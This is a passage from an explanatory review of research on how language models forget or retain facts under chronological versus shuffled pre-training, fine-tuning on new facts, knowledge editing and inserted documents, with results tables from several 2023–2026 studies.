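The recovery in the next epoch looks like relearning, since the model trains on each person's 2005 record about 40 more times. In cyclic training, recovery can also begin before the material is repeated. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) describes language models trained on documents in a fixed, repeating order. Their loss on a document rose as training moved on to others, but began to fall again several steps before the document was repeated. Zhao and Zhu don't report whether anything similar happened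 with their years.

In linear regression, theory shows that repeating the tasks in a cycle eventually removes the forgetting if one set of weights fits them all. Dated records should meet that condition, because the year determines which answer is right. But the model trained on the years in order was still forgetting facts from earlier years in its fifth cycle.

### Why an ordered model can ignore the date

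Every record in these two runs begins with its year, so a model could learn which employer goes with which year. Zhao and Zhu use information theory to explain why the model trained on ordered records mostly doesn't learn this.

Suppose a stretch of training includes ten records about Ana Brel. In shuffled order, five might come from her years at the bank and five from her years at the shipping company. A model that ignores the year can at best give each employer a probability of 50%, for a loss of one bit per record, while a model that uses the year can reduce the loss to zero. In chronological order, all ten records come from about the same time and name the same employer, so ignoring the year doesn't increase the loss.

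In general, the cost of ignoring the year within a stretch of training is

R = H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y)

Zhao and Zhu measured how much knowing the year reduces uncertainty about the value of a person's attribute, a quantity called conditional mutual information. It was at most 0.01 bits per record in chronological order and 0.69 bits in shuffled order. The gap is so large because a person's details rarely change from one record to the next in chronological order, where values stay the same in 99% of consecutive records about a person, compared with about 20% after shuffling.

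R is the same in both orders over the whole corpus, because shuffling doesn't change which records it contains. The argument therefore works only if the model's weights mainly reflect recent training, so it assumes some forgetting. It explains why the ordered model doesn't learn to keep the old and new answers apart, but not why the influence of earlier records fades.

The ordered model does make some use of the year. Zhao and Zhu took 115 questions whose answer in 2024 differs from the answer in an earlier year. They ran each question once with the earlier year and once with 2024, then copied one internal activation from the 2024 run into the other run and measured how much this changed the answer. In the shuffled model's first attention block, the year already had an effect at the position where the answer appears. In the ordered model, this effect built up gradually through the twelve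 layers, and the year influenced the answer much less.

The accuracy scores don't show how much older information the ordered model still stores. A wrong answer about 2005 could come from a model that has lost the 2005 employer or from one that still stores it but gives the newer employer more weight.

### Faster updates after ordered training

Ordered models were easier to update. For each test, Zhao and Zhu trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model, on one sentence containing a new fact. They counted the steps until the new answer became more probable than the answer the model had previously favoured. They repeated this for three model sizes and for records with dates, without dates, and with dates on a random half. The ordered models needed 27% to 58% fewer steps in every comparison, whether the update changed a known person's record or added a new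 person.

The table shows the median number of steps needed to change a known person's record.

| Parameters | Dated records, ordered | Dated records, shuffled | Undated records, ordered | Undated records, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 53 | 73 | 51 | 88 |
| 350 million | 55 | 90 | 50 | 116 |
| 682 million | 54 | 87.5 | 49 | 118 |

The saving was larger for facts that change often. With dated records and the smallest model, it was 46% for employers and their cities and 24% for universities and fields of study. The saving persisted when Zhao and Zhu used other optimizers, other learning rates and full fine-tuning, and when they trained three more pairs of models from different random starting points.

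They derive a formula for the number of steps:

steps ≈ D / (η · A · ‖g₀‖₁)

D is the gap in log probability between the old answer and the new one before the update, and η is the learning rate. ‖g₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries at the first step, which measures how strongly the new sentence drives changes in the weights. A is a constant that corrects for changes in speed during the update. The correlation between the predicted and actual numbers of steps was 0.91. D differs much less between the two orders than the initial gradient does, so according to the formula, ordered models update faster mainly because their initial gradients are larger.

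The formula overstates the advantage in some cases. In the smallest pair with dated records, the ordered model had a 3% larger gap and twice the gradient, so it should have needed about half as many steps, but it needed only 27% fewer. One likely reason is that updates to shuffled models speed up more as they proceed. In the undated pair of the same size, the average speed was 1.8 times the initial speed for the shuffled model and 1.3 times for the ordered one.

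When the gradient is large, training on a single sentence can change the model's answer a lot, which is useful if the sentence is a correction. Later training might also overwrite an ordered model's answers more easily for the same reason, but this is an inference, and Zhao and Zhu didn't test it with a long run of unrelated text.

### Shuffling old records and ordering recent ones

Zhao and Zhu tried to train a model that remembers the past and is also easy to keep up to date. They split each person's records at the start of 2021. They shuffled the earlier records and kept their dates. They left the later records in chronological order and removed the dates from half of them. A control model trained on exactly the same records, all shuffled.

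Only the model trained on the mixed corpus had high accuracy both on dated questions about the past and on undated questions about the present. It also needed 16% to 44% fewer steps to update than the control. The updates damaged 5% to 57% fewer facts about other people, depending on whether Zhao and Zhu changed one fact, many facts together, or several batches in sequence.

A repeat of the experiment used invented software tools, whose settings change from version to version. When the question named a version, both models answered correctly at least 99.9% of the time. When it didn't, the model trained on the mixed corpus gave the latest setting 98% of the time, and the fully shuffled model only 26%. The shuffled model had retained the latest settings, since it could give them when asked by version, but without a version number it had little to indicate which setting was current. Chronological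 order supplies that information because the model trains on the latest value last.

A short extra stage of training can have the same effect on a model already trained in shuffled order. Zhao and Zhu started from a 110-million-parameter model that gave the latest value for 25% of undated questions. They trained it further on records it had already seen, with the recent ones in order and a shuffled sample of older, dated ones mixed in. It then answered 93% of the undated questions correctly, and still answered 98% of the dated ones correctly. Further training on the same records in fully shuffled order left it at 22% on the undated questions.

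Dates only partly protect older facts when someone edits a newer one. Zhao and Zhu applied four published editing methods, which calculate a weight change for a particular fact instead of training on a text about it. With three of them, changing a person's latest record in the model trained on the mixed corpus altered about 15% of the answers about that person's past. With the fourth, ROME, it altered about 80%, and the fully shuffled model did no better.

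### The comparison at six billion parameters

Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, compared chronological and shuffled training on real text. They trained two models with 6 billion parameters, each on 2.5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of repeated snapshots of the web. The ordered model went through the snapshots from 2018 to 2025 in sequence, with about 315 billion tokens per year, and the researchers saved a checkpoint, or copy of the model, for each year. The shuffled model trained on a random mix of snapshots from 2020 to 2024.

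"Chronological" has a looser meaning here than in the biographies. The snapshots are ordered by when Common Crawl collected the pages, and a page collected in 2024 may have been online for ten years.

To test the models, Fabre and colleagues built KairosQA, a set of questions about facts that change, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets in a given year. They took the facts from Wikidata, an open database, and kept those whose answer changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. They kept only subjects with popular Wikipedia pages, so that the models would have had a fair chance to learn the answers. This left 7,167 subject-relation pairs. Of the questions for 2024, 38% are about sports teams, 22% about awards, 15% about head coaches and 13% about public or other positions.

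Each question follows five solved examples from the same year. In the multiple-choice version, the model ranks about four answers by probability, and most of the wrong answers are correct for neighbouring years. A model that has learned every club a footballer has played for can still fail if it hasn't learned when he played for each. In the free-text version, the model writes its own answer, and the score depends on how many words that answer shares with the correct one.

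The shuffled model was most accurate on facts from around 2015 and 2020, and its accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing for 2024. More training did little to change this, since its checkpoints had nearly the same profile at every length of training. The ordered checkpoints behaved differently. Each was most accurate on the year just before its training data ended, and accuracy fell for years after the end. These are the multiple-choice scores of the last ordered checkpoint, for which guessing would give about 25%:

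| Year in the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 34.1% |
| 2019 | 33.2% |
| 2020 | 32.4% |
| 2021 | 33.8% |
| 2022 | 35.2% |
| 2023 | 38.2% |
| 2024 | 38.6% |
| 2025 | 38.3% |

The best and worst years differ by about six percentage points, which is a large gap given how little the model improves on guessing in any year. It scores 13.6 points above guessing for 2024 but 7.4 points above for 2020, a little over half as much. The scores don't fall steadily as the facts get older, since 2018 is slightly higher than 2020.

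These scores come from different questions, so they don't measure retention directly. Measuring it requires testing an early checkpoint and a late one on questions about the same year. Fabre and colleagues plot this comparison and describe a relative loss of older knowledge. The later checkpoints have also trained on far more text, which improves their answers in general and can hide some of the forgetting. In the free-text test, this extra training partly made up for the loss.

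Fabre and colleagues tried to recover the older facts by averaging the weights of checkpoints from different years. In every year from 2018 to 2025, all four averages they tested scored lower than the last checkpoint, so averaging did not combine the facts from different periods into one model.

Training in chronological order did not reduce general ability. The documentation for the released models, Kyutai's *Sequential Helium 6B*, gives both the ordered and shuffled models an overall score of 77.0 on OLMES, a collection of standard tests. The ordered model scored higher on MMLU (59.2 against 56.9) and lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (78.9 against 81.2). The shuffled model led for the first half of training, and the ordered model caught up in the last third.

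Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, also trained on web text in date order, to build models for financial research that contain no information about the future. Their largest model, with 4 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 58.1% on seven reasoning tests. LLaMA-7B and Gemma-3-4B, which had no restriction on dates, averaged 66.1% and 69.2%. They attribute gaps like these mostly to scale. They didn't compare against a model trained on the same text in shuffled order, so their results can't show whether order contributed.

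### Different years of data

The two 6-billion-parameter runs differ in their data as well as their order. Fabre and colleagues trained the shuffled model before the project began, and its snapshots cover only 2020 to 2024. The ordered model's snapshots also cover 2018, 2019 and 2025.

The extra year at the end could help the last ordered checkpoint on questions about 2024, because pages from 2025 also describe the previous year. It can't explain the whole pattern, since the earlier checkpoints, which had no 2025 data, also did best on the year just before their data ended. The amount of text from 2024 probably doesn't explain it either. The shuffled run did far worse on 2024, though it had about 500 billion tokens from that year if it drew evenly on its five years, compared with 315 billion in the ordered run.

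Both models trained on later pages about 2018 and 2019, but only the ordered model also trained on snapshots from those years. This should help it on older facts, so the comparison may understate how much chronological order increases forgetting.

Fabre and colleagues argue that the older snapshots gave the ordered model no unfair advantage because their text is of lower quality. They cite a test in which replacing 2021 text with 2024 text at the end of training improved general benchmark scores. This is a reasonable argument about general ability, but it has little bearing on whether a 2018 snapshot helps a model answer questions about 2018.

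### How much of the recency comes from annealing

The way Fabre and colleagues finished each checkpoint could also favour recent facts. They branched off from the main run and annealed the model, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 over 30,000 steps. At 4.2 million tokens per step, this took about 126 billion tokens, or two-fifths of a year's data in the ordered run. For each ordered checkpoint, they annealed on text from its final year. That was the only text the model saw at a falling learning rate, and no later training could disturb what it learned from it.

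One of their experiments could have separated the two effects, but they report no KairosQA results for it. They took the ordered model's 2021 checkpoint and annealed it on text from 2024, which raised its OLMES score from 71.7% to 73.2%. If the annealed model did best on facts from 2023, annealing would be enough to create the recency peak. If it still did best on facts from 2020, the order of the main run would matter more.

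Another experiment shows that the choice of annealing text does affect which facts the model can recall. Fabre and colleagues annealed the last ordered checkpoint on an equal mix of 2025 text and educational pages from 2020. In the multiple-choice test, accuracy improved slightly on older facts and fell on facts from 2021 to 2025. In the free-text test, accuracy on older facts did not improve. Changing the proportions only moved accuracy from one period to the other. This supports some role for annealing, but the mix also halved the amount of 2025 text, so the learning rate may not explain the lower scores on recent years.

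A preference for the latest facts can arise without annealing. In Zhao and Zhu's main runs, the learning rate fell gradually over five epochs, and the ordered model favoured the latest year in every epoch, including the first, when the rate was still high. Their extra stage of training on ordered records, which used a constant learning rate, also produced a strong preference for the latest answers.

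The scores of the last large checkpoint are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It did almost as well on questions about 2023 as on those about 2024 and 2025, although its annealing text came only from 2025. Some of that text would have described 2023, so annealing could have raised the 2023 score too. Annealing seems unlikely to account for the whole peak in the 6-billion-parameter model, but its share is unknown. Kyutai offers copies of the ordered checkpoints for 2020 to 2024 without annealing, and testing them on KairosQA would show how much of the peak was present before annealing.

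### Why the loss is severe in one study and mild in the other

The ordered biography model lost most of its ability to answer questions about earlier years, while the ordered web model lost only part of that ability. The tests account for some of this difference. Zhao and Zhu's model had to pick the right answer from every value in the data, so its accuracy could drop almost to zero. KairosQA's test is multiple choice, so a model that had forgotten everything would still score about 25%.

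The training text is probably a more important reason. Once training moves past the 2005 biographies, the model doesn't see anyone's 2005 employer again until the next epoch. Web snapshots, by contrast, repeat old facts because old pages stay online and new pages describe the past. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimates the age of pages in C4, a training corpus made from a Common Crawl snapshot, by looking up when the Internet Archive first recorded them. About 92% dated from 2011 to 2019, and a noticeable share of the rest was 10 to 20 years old. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a 2023 snapshot contained many old versions of Wikipedia pages, from as far back as 2016. In RedPajama, a large open corpus, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

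The shuffled web model provides further evidence. It trained on no snapshots from before 2020, yet 2015 was one of its two best years, so the later snapshots must have contained plenty of text about 2015. Restatement would also explain why it did so badly on 2024, since a fact from 2024 can appear only in the last of its five years of data, while a fact from 2020 can appear in all five. Fabre and colleagues suggest this explanation, and they found the same decline on recent facts in other open models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Olmo 3. They didn't count how often each fact appears, so the link between repetition and accuracy in these models is still an inference.

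Zhao and Zhu's experiments give more direct evidence that restating old facts protects them. They took Gemma-2-9B, a Google model that was already trained, and trained it for another 140 million tokens on a mix of ordinary web text and 5,324 facts from KairosQA. The mix included dated questions and answers about each fact's whole history, and accuracy on past years for these facts rose from 40% to 99%. For KairosQA facts left out of the mix, the model got wrong about a quarter of the past-year questions it had previously answered correctly. This loss was about the same whether the recent records were in chronological or shuffled order, so including a fact in the mix mattered more than the order. Accuracy on CounterFact, a different test set, barely changed, going from 89.0% to 88.9%.

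Superseded answers probably add to the forgetting in the biographies. Each new employer appears in the same kind of sentence as the old one, with only the year to tell them apart, so training on the new answer directly weakens the old one. Web text often presents old and new answers together. A footballer's page from 2025 may list all his clubs with dates, which restates the earlier answers and links them to the right years. This too is an inference, since neither study measured how often such pages appear. Both studies' yearly questions concern facts that change, so neither shows how chronological order affects a fact that stays true but stops appearing in the text.

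The number of training steps can't explain why the web model lost less. It trained for about 75,000 steps on each year, or about 375,000 steps between the end of 2020 and the end of 2025. The smallest biography model trained for only about 7,000 steps between the end of 2005 and the end of an epoch.

Model size may matter, but lack of capacity didn't cause the biography model to forget. A model of the same size trained on the same records in shuffled order could answer questions about all the years. By the earlier method of counting bits, one person's full history takes a few hundred bits, so all 24,000 histories take less than 10 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 110 million parameters can hold about 220 million bits.

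A larger model might still forget less for another reason, such as less overlap between its internal representations of different facts. Comparing the two studies can't show whether it does, because the larger model also trained on a different kind of text. Training a 6-billion-parameter model on the biographies, or a 110-million-parameter model on the ordered web snapshots, would separate the effect of size from the effect of the text.

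## Experiments that add new facts to a trained model

Training two models from scratch to compare data orders is expensive, so many researchers instead teach new facts to a trained model and test whether it retains the older ones. Wang and colleagues did this with Pythia and Qwen. In most of these experiments, the older facts don't appear in the new training data, so theory predicts some forgetting. The open questions are how much the model forgets and what increases or reduces the forgetting.

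### Twenty facts in a row

In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, O'Neill (2026) taught twenty invented facts to Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. One is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Most of the facts contradict common knowledge in this way, so the model can't answer questions about them by guessing. O'Neill trained a LoRA adapter on one fact at a time, for 192 steps each, and merged the adapter into the model's weights before starting on the next fact.

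The experiment compared two kinds of training text. One repeated the sentence that states the fact, with only trivial changes around it. The other used 24 varied examples: paraphrases, questions with answers, worked-out consequences, and contrasts with what people would expect. After training on the twentieth fact, the model answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly when trained on repeated statements, and 46% when trained on varied examples.

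Some questions tested the fact directly or in other words. Others required the model to apply the fact or combine it with general knowledge. For example, one question was whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. Repeated statements taught the facts at first, since the model correctly answered 65% of the questions about a fact before it trained on any later facts. In a separate test with single facts, it got 97% of the direct questions right after only 24 training steps.

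These percentages count questions rather than facts. Three runs with nineteen earlier facts each give 57 cases. The model failed every question about the fact in 54 of those cases with repeated statements, but in only three with varied examples. The 46% therefore mostly describes facts about which the model could still answer some questions but not others.

On a second set of facts, accuracy was 2.9% with repeated statements and 36.8% with varied examples. The model had answered 59% and 72% of the questions correctly after training, so differences in initial learning don't explain the gap. With repeated statements, nearly all of the loss came by the time the model had trained on five later facts. Facts that contradicted common knowledge survived better than neutral ones, by about 12 percentage points, although O'Neill had predicted the opposite. That difference is uncertain, partly because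 the two kinds of fact came with different questions.

When O'Neill extended the varied training to a hundred facts, accuracy on the earlier ones levelled off at 25% to 28%. In another hundred-fact experiment, with learning rates tuned separately for each method, accuracy ended at 33% to 38% for varied examples and 9% to 12% for repeated statements. Varied examples had the advantage with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so it doesn't depend on adapters.

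Training on repeated statements also damaged the model's other abilities. Its score on a set of general tests fell from about 80% to between 3% and 37%. When O'Neill put a new fact in the prompt, the model answered only 8% of questions about it, compared with 74% after it was taught twenty facts through varied examples. Gentler training, with 24 steps per fact, left the general score at 54%, but accuracy on the earlier facts was still only 6%. General damage therefore explains part of the loss of earlier facts, but probably not all of it.

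### The training of the later facts

In these experiments, the earlier and later facts always had the same kind of training, so the results can't show whether varied examples protect the facts they teach or do less harm to facts learned earlier. O'Neill separated the two possibilities by teaching the model 24 facts with one of the two methods and then ten more with the same method or the other, covering all four combinations. The test included only questions about the earlier facts that the model answered correctly after both kinds of initial training. The table gives the share it still answered correctly at the end.

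| Training of the earlier fact | Later facts taught by repeated statements | Later facts taught by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

On average across the rows, switching the later facts to varied examples raised retention by 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 29 to 46). Switching the earlier fact to varied examples changed retention by −2.4 points (interval −9 to 4), so how the model had learned the earlier fact had no clear effect.

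In the matrix memory, too, the number of steps it took to learn the earlier fact makes no difference once its answer is exact.

Varied examples still help the model answer more kinds of question about the earlier fact to begin with, especially those that require using the fact. This test doesn't measure that benefit because it included only questions that both methods had taught.

A more serious doubt is whether the later training damaged the earlier facts in particular. Even with the earlier fact in its prompt, the model scored 45.5 points lower after later training on repeated statements than after later training on varied examples. Some of its answers after training on repeated statements also degenerated into repetition. Excluding those questions reduced the 37.6-point effect only to 36.8 points, but a less visible breakdown could still account for much of it.

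The two methods may also change the model by different amounts. Both used 192 steps, but that many steps on one sentence can change the model's outputs much more than the same number on varied text. In another experiment, O'Neill trained the model on repeated statements and added a penalty for changing its output probabilities. With the stronger of two penalties, accuracy on earlier facts after training on twenty facts was 36% instead of 1%, and scores on general tests fell by 5 points instead of 66. The model also learned new facts less well, correctly answering only 49% of questions about a fact immediately after training on it. Variety in the later text may therefore help partly because it limits the overall change to the model.

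### Distillation and separated updates

Context distillation is another way to put a fact into the weights. A teacher model has the fact in its prompt, a student model doesn't, and training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. In the offline version, the student trains on text that the teacher generated beforehand. In the online version, the student generates the text during training, and the teacher's probabilities serve as the target.

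After twenty facts were added, accuracy on the earlier ones was about 14% with offline distillation and 27% to 32% with two online versions. All three methods did better than repeated statements and worse than varied examples. The comparison is hard to interpret because, by the end, 35% to 46% of the distilled models' outputs had fallen into loops.

The choice of teacher seems to have caused much of this damage. When each new teacher was the student's latest version, errors from one round carried over into the next. In a separate comparison, O'Neill used the original model as the teacher throughout. Accuracy on earlier facts was still only 54%, but it was 21% with a changing teacher, and the general test score rose by 2 points instead of falling by 31.

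O'Neill also tried to keep the updates for different facts apart with O-LoRA, a published method that pushes each new adapter to use directions at right angles to those of earlier adapters. The model still lost the earlier facts, which suggests that overlap between updates isn't the only cause of interference. The facts may have been lost because separating the adapters doesn't separate the model's representations of the questions. The representation of a question about Zorvathine can have a component along the directions of several adapters, so a later adapter can still change the answer.

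O'Neill tried a more direct method, which did little better. It calculated how each update would affect the loss on earlier facts, then removed the part of the update that would raise that loss. This improved retention by only 1.4 points, no more than removing a random part of the same size. The calculation predicted the immediate effect of an update well, with a correlation of 0.80, but its correlation with forgetting over the whole sequence was −0.26. The calculation is a linear approximation, which can be accurate for one step and still fail over thousands because each step changes the representations that the next one acts on.

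### Wrong answers and likely sentences

Even when the model answered every question about a fact incorrectly, the original sentence stating it kept much of the log probability it had gained in training. For facts taught by repeated statements, the median share kept was 69%. Later training also raised the probability of similar sentences the model had never seen, and 57% of the gain remained after subtracting that general rise.

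About seven in ten of the wrong answers included details from a fact taught later. For example, the model might give Zorvathine the properties of an invented substance it was taught about later. The invented example of Ana Brel's birthplace showed the same pattern. Even if the model still assigns a fact a higher likelihood than it did before being taught it, it may not be able to use that fact. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* examines whether facts remain usable by teaching OLMo 2 1B about invented people and then testing it on 422 real facts it knew before.

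### New people and old associations

The damage in O'Neill's experiments came from training on one fact at a time, but Zucchet and colleagues also found rapid forgetting when a model trained on many new people together. They fine-tuned their 44-million-parameter model, which had learned synthetic biographies of 64,000 people, on 1,000 to 16,000 new people. Performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people.

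They trace part of the problem to overconfidence. A model that has learned about individuals makes confident predictions about people who weren't in its training data, and most of these predictions are wrong. Its loss on new people therefore starts higher than that of a model that has learned only how common each city or employer is. Early fine-tuning has to correct this overconfidence, which damages the model's answers about the original people.

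The average loss on the original people rose nearly to that of a model with no knowledge of individuals, but accuracy stayed above zero, so the collapse was less complete than one would expect from the loss alone. In a hypothetical case with 200 equally common cities, a model with no knowledge of individuals has a loss of 5.3. A model that gives the right city a probability of 100% for half the people and 0.0025% for the other half has the same average loss, but still answers half the questions correctly.

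Fine-tuning a model on people already in its training data caused no such collapse. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared much more often than the rest. The model was accurate on the frequent group but got only about half of the other people's attributes right. Further training on the less frequent group raised accuracy on that group to nearly 70%, without the rapid drop that new people had caused. Resuming training at a higher learning rate is therefore not enough to cause the collapse, which also depends on the people being new.

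To find where the damage occurs, the researchers looked at the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. These patterns changed very little during fine-tuning. The researchers then trained a small feed-forward network, without attention, to match 8,192 random keys to 30 possible values. When they added new pairs, the network showed the same rapid loss and slower learning. They conclude that new associations corrupt old ones mainly in the feed-forward layers. The evidence supports this explanation only indirectly, because a similar pattern in a small network doesn't prove that the same changes caused it in the language model.

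Zucchet and colleagues also divided a population into groups and trained a model on each group in turn, without repeating any. The model became faster at learning new groups, but forgetting also became more severe and happened much faster than learning. When there were eight groups and the learning rate fell almost to zero by the end, the model remembered more about the second-to-last group than about the last, because the final steps were too small to teach it the new people or erase the previous ones. But in a longer run with 32 groups, the model eventually lost older knowledge even at low rates, after enough changes of group.

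### Recall can fall while perplexity improves

People who run continued pre-training often judge its progress by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, tested whether lower perplexity means a model is learning the facts in its new documents. They collected up-to-date versions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages connected with 100 people and places, and trained three instruction-tuned models on them with LoRA for ten epochs.

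After each epoch, the models answered ten questions about each person or place. The score was the average share of the correct answer's words that the model produced. The table shows the results for ordinary LoRA training.

| Epoch | OLMo 7B | LLaMA 1B | LLaMA 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41% | 30% | 52% |
| 2 | 45% | 35% | 52% |
| 4 | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| 6 | 39% | 40% | 51% |
| 8 | 38% | 40% | 51% |
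| 10 | 35% | 40% | 51% |

Perplexity fell throughout in every model. In OLMo, recall rose briefly and then dropped below its starting level. Recall in the smaller LLaMA model rose ten points and kept most of that gain, while recall in the larger one ended about where it began. Lower perplexity did not reliably indicate better recall, but recall did not collapse in every model.

In a more extreme experiment, the researchers trained the smaller LLaMA model on only the 100 main pages for 100 epochs. Perplexity fell quickly and levelled off. Recall peaked at 37% to 38% between epochs 3 and 5, then dropped to between 20% and 23%, below the 30% the model scored before this training.

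This is a different kind of loss from the one in O'Neill's experiments. The same pages came back in every epoch, so facts disappearing from the training data can't explain it. More likely, too many passes over a small set of pages damaged the model's ability to answer questions. Its average score on two unrelated multiple-choice tests fell from 50% to below 30% within ten epochs. Guessing would give about 29%, since one test has four options and the other has three. The model may have become worse at responding to questions in general, because it was trained on plain text while the tests required it to follow instructions.

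Mousavi and colleagues also report that models repeatedly learned and forgot individual people and places. They counted a person or place as known when the model's average score on it reached 60%, and as forgotten when the score dropped below that. A change in one or two answers out of ten could therefore change the category, so these counts exaggerate how much knowledge the models gained and lost. In the fourth epoch, for example, the researchers counted ten people and places as forgotten by the larger LLaMA model, although the model's average score was only four points lower than before training.

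A stronger result is that all three models scored lower on people and places that Wikipedia mentions less often, and most of OLMo's improvement came from those mentioned frequently. Mousavi and colleagues attribute this to how often the subjects had appeared in earlier training data, but their experiments don't control for other differences between the groups, such as question difficulty.

### Strongly learned and similar concepts

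In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied which facts a model is most likely to lose. They took facts about the properties, parts and uses of 1,000 real concepts, such as "dog", and gave each concept an invented name. They first trained models on 3,075 of these facts in many wordings, then on synthetic biographies unrelated to the concepts.

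For each concept, Yao and colleagues measured how much the right answer's logit, the score a model converts into a probability, rose in the first stage and fell in the second. Scores that rose more in the first stage also fell more in the second, in models from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between learning a concept strongly and keeping it.

Some of this relationship is unavoidable because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the score at the end of the first stage. Suppose one concept gains 10 points and loses 8, and another gains 4 and loses 3.6. The first has the larger loss but keeps 20% of its gain, while the second keeps only 10%. A correlation between gains and losses therefore doesn't show that strongly learned facts have lower retention. Testing that would require comparing the share of each gain that remains.

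They also identified the connections inside each model that contributed most to its answers about a concept. In the second stage, models lost more knowledge of concepts whose connections formed a denser network, with a rank correlation of 0.46 in GPT-2 Large. But density was almost equally correlated with how much knowledge the model gained in the first stage, at 0.45. Density may therefore mainly indicate how strongly the model had learned a concept, rather than a separate weakness that makes the concept easy to forget.

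The study gives clearer evidence that models learn a concept less well alongside similar ones. Yao and colleagues trained models on each concept together with 100 others that were most similar to it, moderately similar or least similar. In GPT-2 Large, the average probability of the right answer was 57.5% with the most similar concepts, 67.2% with moderately similar ones and 75.9% with the least similar. The pattern remained when similar concepts shared no words in their descriptions. It agrees with what Kaplan and colleagues found for realistic names and random identifiers. However, because this experiment mixed the concepts together, it measures competition during learning rather than the loss of an earlier fact.

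In LLaMA 8B, the effect almost disappeared by the end of training under the same conditions, with probabilities between 85.1% and 86.7%. Using only the 20 most and least similar concepts made the difference clear again. The researchers found that similar concepts mainly slowed learning in this larger model, and that it could catch up if trained long enough.

GPT-2 Large was also taught some recent real-world facts and then trained on the biographies. When the second stage included none of the real-world facts, the model's accuracy on them afterwards was 1.93%. Accuracy was far higher with replay, up to 86%. So a model can lose nearly all recall of real facts, as well as invented ones, when later training contains nothing about them.

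### The claim that pre-training makes models retentive

These results seem to conflict with an older, more optimistic claim. In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) argued that neural networks start out forgetful and that pre-training makes them retentive. They took 23 types of fact, such as birthplaces, capitals and manufacturers, with 10,000 facts of each type, and wrote each fact in five ways. They then trained BERT and GPT-2, two early transformer language models, on one type after another. After all 23, they started again from the first.

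Models that began with random weights forgot most of one type of fact as soon as they trained on another, often scoring zero on the earlier type. Repeating the cycle hardly helped. Pre-trained models also forgot in the first cycles, but they retained more with each repetition and could eventually answer questions about all 23 types. The researchers also pre-trained a BERT model for 1.5 million steps and tested copies from different points. The ability to retain facts over repeated cycles had appeared by step 80,000, and longer pre-training made it stronger.

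O'Neill's results don't contradict this finding, but they show that pre-training doesn't always prevent forgetting. Qwen3-4B, which is also pre-trained and is much larger than BERT or GPT-2, lost nearly all its recall of facts taught by repeated statements. It was trained on each fact in a single block, and the fact never appeared in training again. Cao and colleagues also saw forgetting in their first cycle, when conditions were similar. Pre-training may therefore help a model combine facts that recur during training without protecting facts that appear in only one period. Testing this would require teaching O'Neill's twenty facts in repeated cycles.

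Repetition doesn't always prevent forgetting. In a 100-epoch experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, a pre-trained model's recall fell even though it saw the same pages repeatedly. Cao and colleagues tested facts with short prompts close to the training sentences, whereas Mousavi and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models questions about long documents. A model may still be able to fill in the missing word in a short sentence after it has lost the ability to answer a differently worded question.

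Later evidence supports some details of *Retentive or Forgetful?* better than its general claim. For example, pre-trained models forgot a country's official language more when they next learned related facts, such as people's native languages, than when they learned unrelated facts, such as occupations. This fits later findings that similar facts interfere with each other.

Accuracy on a fact type also sometimes collapsed after one step of the cycle and recovered after the next, although the model hadn't trained on that type again. Most of these collapses followed training on facts with few possible answers, such as which of seven continents a place is in. Interference in the matrix memory was likewise worst when all the new facts had the same answer. When Cao and colleagues mixed several fact types into each step, the collapses were rarer and less severe, and the models reached stable recall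 sooner. The quick recoveries also suggest that the facts were still stored when the model answered incorrectly.

### Differences from pre-training on mixed text

Developers pre-train language models on trillions of tokens of mixed text, and any one fact takes up a tiny part of a training step. In the 6-billion-parameter run by Fabre and colleagues, a 20-token sentence would make up about one part in 200,000 of a step. In O'Neill's experiment, one fact filled every step for 192 steps in a row. Any accidental effect on other answers could build up because the batch contained no unrelated text to counter it. Neither the 1% figure nor the 46% figure can therefore serve as an estimate of forgetting in pre-training.

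A batch of mixed web text also contains many people and places that appeared earlier in the model's training. Zucchet and colleagues found no rapid collapse when they fine-tuned on people already in the training data. But they had trained their original model only on biographies of one kind, so their comparison leaves out most of what a web-scale batch contains. None of these experiments shows how many times an old fact would have to appear, and among how much other text, for the model to keep it.

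The experiments could also underestimate forgetting over long periods. O'Neill's model trained for 3,648 more steps after learning the first of its twenty facts, whereas Fabre and colleagues trained their ordered model for about 75,000 steps on each year of web text. If a fact stops appearing early in such a run, the model has many more steps in which to forget it, although each step contains less text that competes with it directly. To measure the net effect, researchers need to add a known fact to an ordinary pre-training stream and test the model on it as training continues.

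## Experiments that insert documents at known points in pre-training

In 2024, Chang and colleagues inserted 120 fictional passages into OLMo's training data and showed how quickly a model loses a new fact in a realistic training run. GPT-4 wrote the passages in the style of an encyclopedia, on subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. The models had 1 or 7 billion parameters.

Forty of the passages appeared once. Another forty appeared ten times in identical words, 100 steps apart, and the last forty appeared ten times in ten different wordings. The models then trained for another 1,500 steps without them. At most 6% of the sequences in any batch contained an invented passage, and the vast majority of batches contained none, so training was close to ordinary pre-training.

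### The shape of the decay

The gain from an exposure faded quickly at first and then more slowly. When Chang and colleagues plotted retention against the logarithm of the number of steps since the peak, the results lay close to a straight line:

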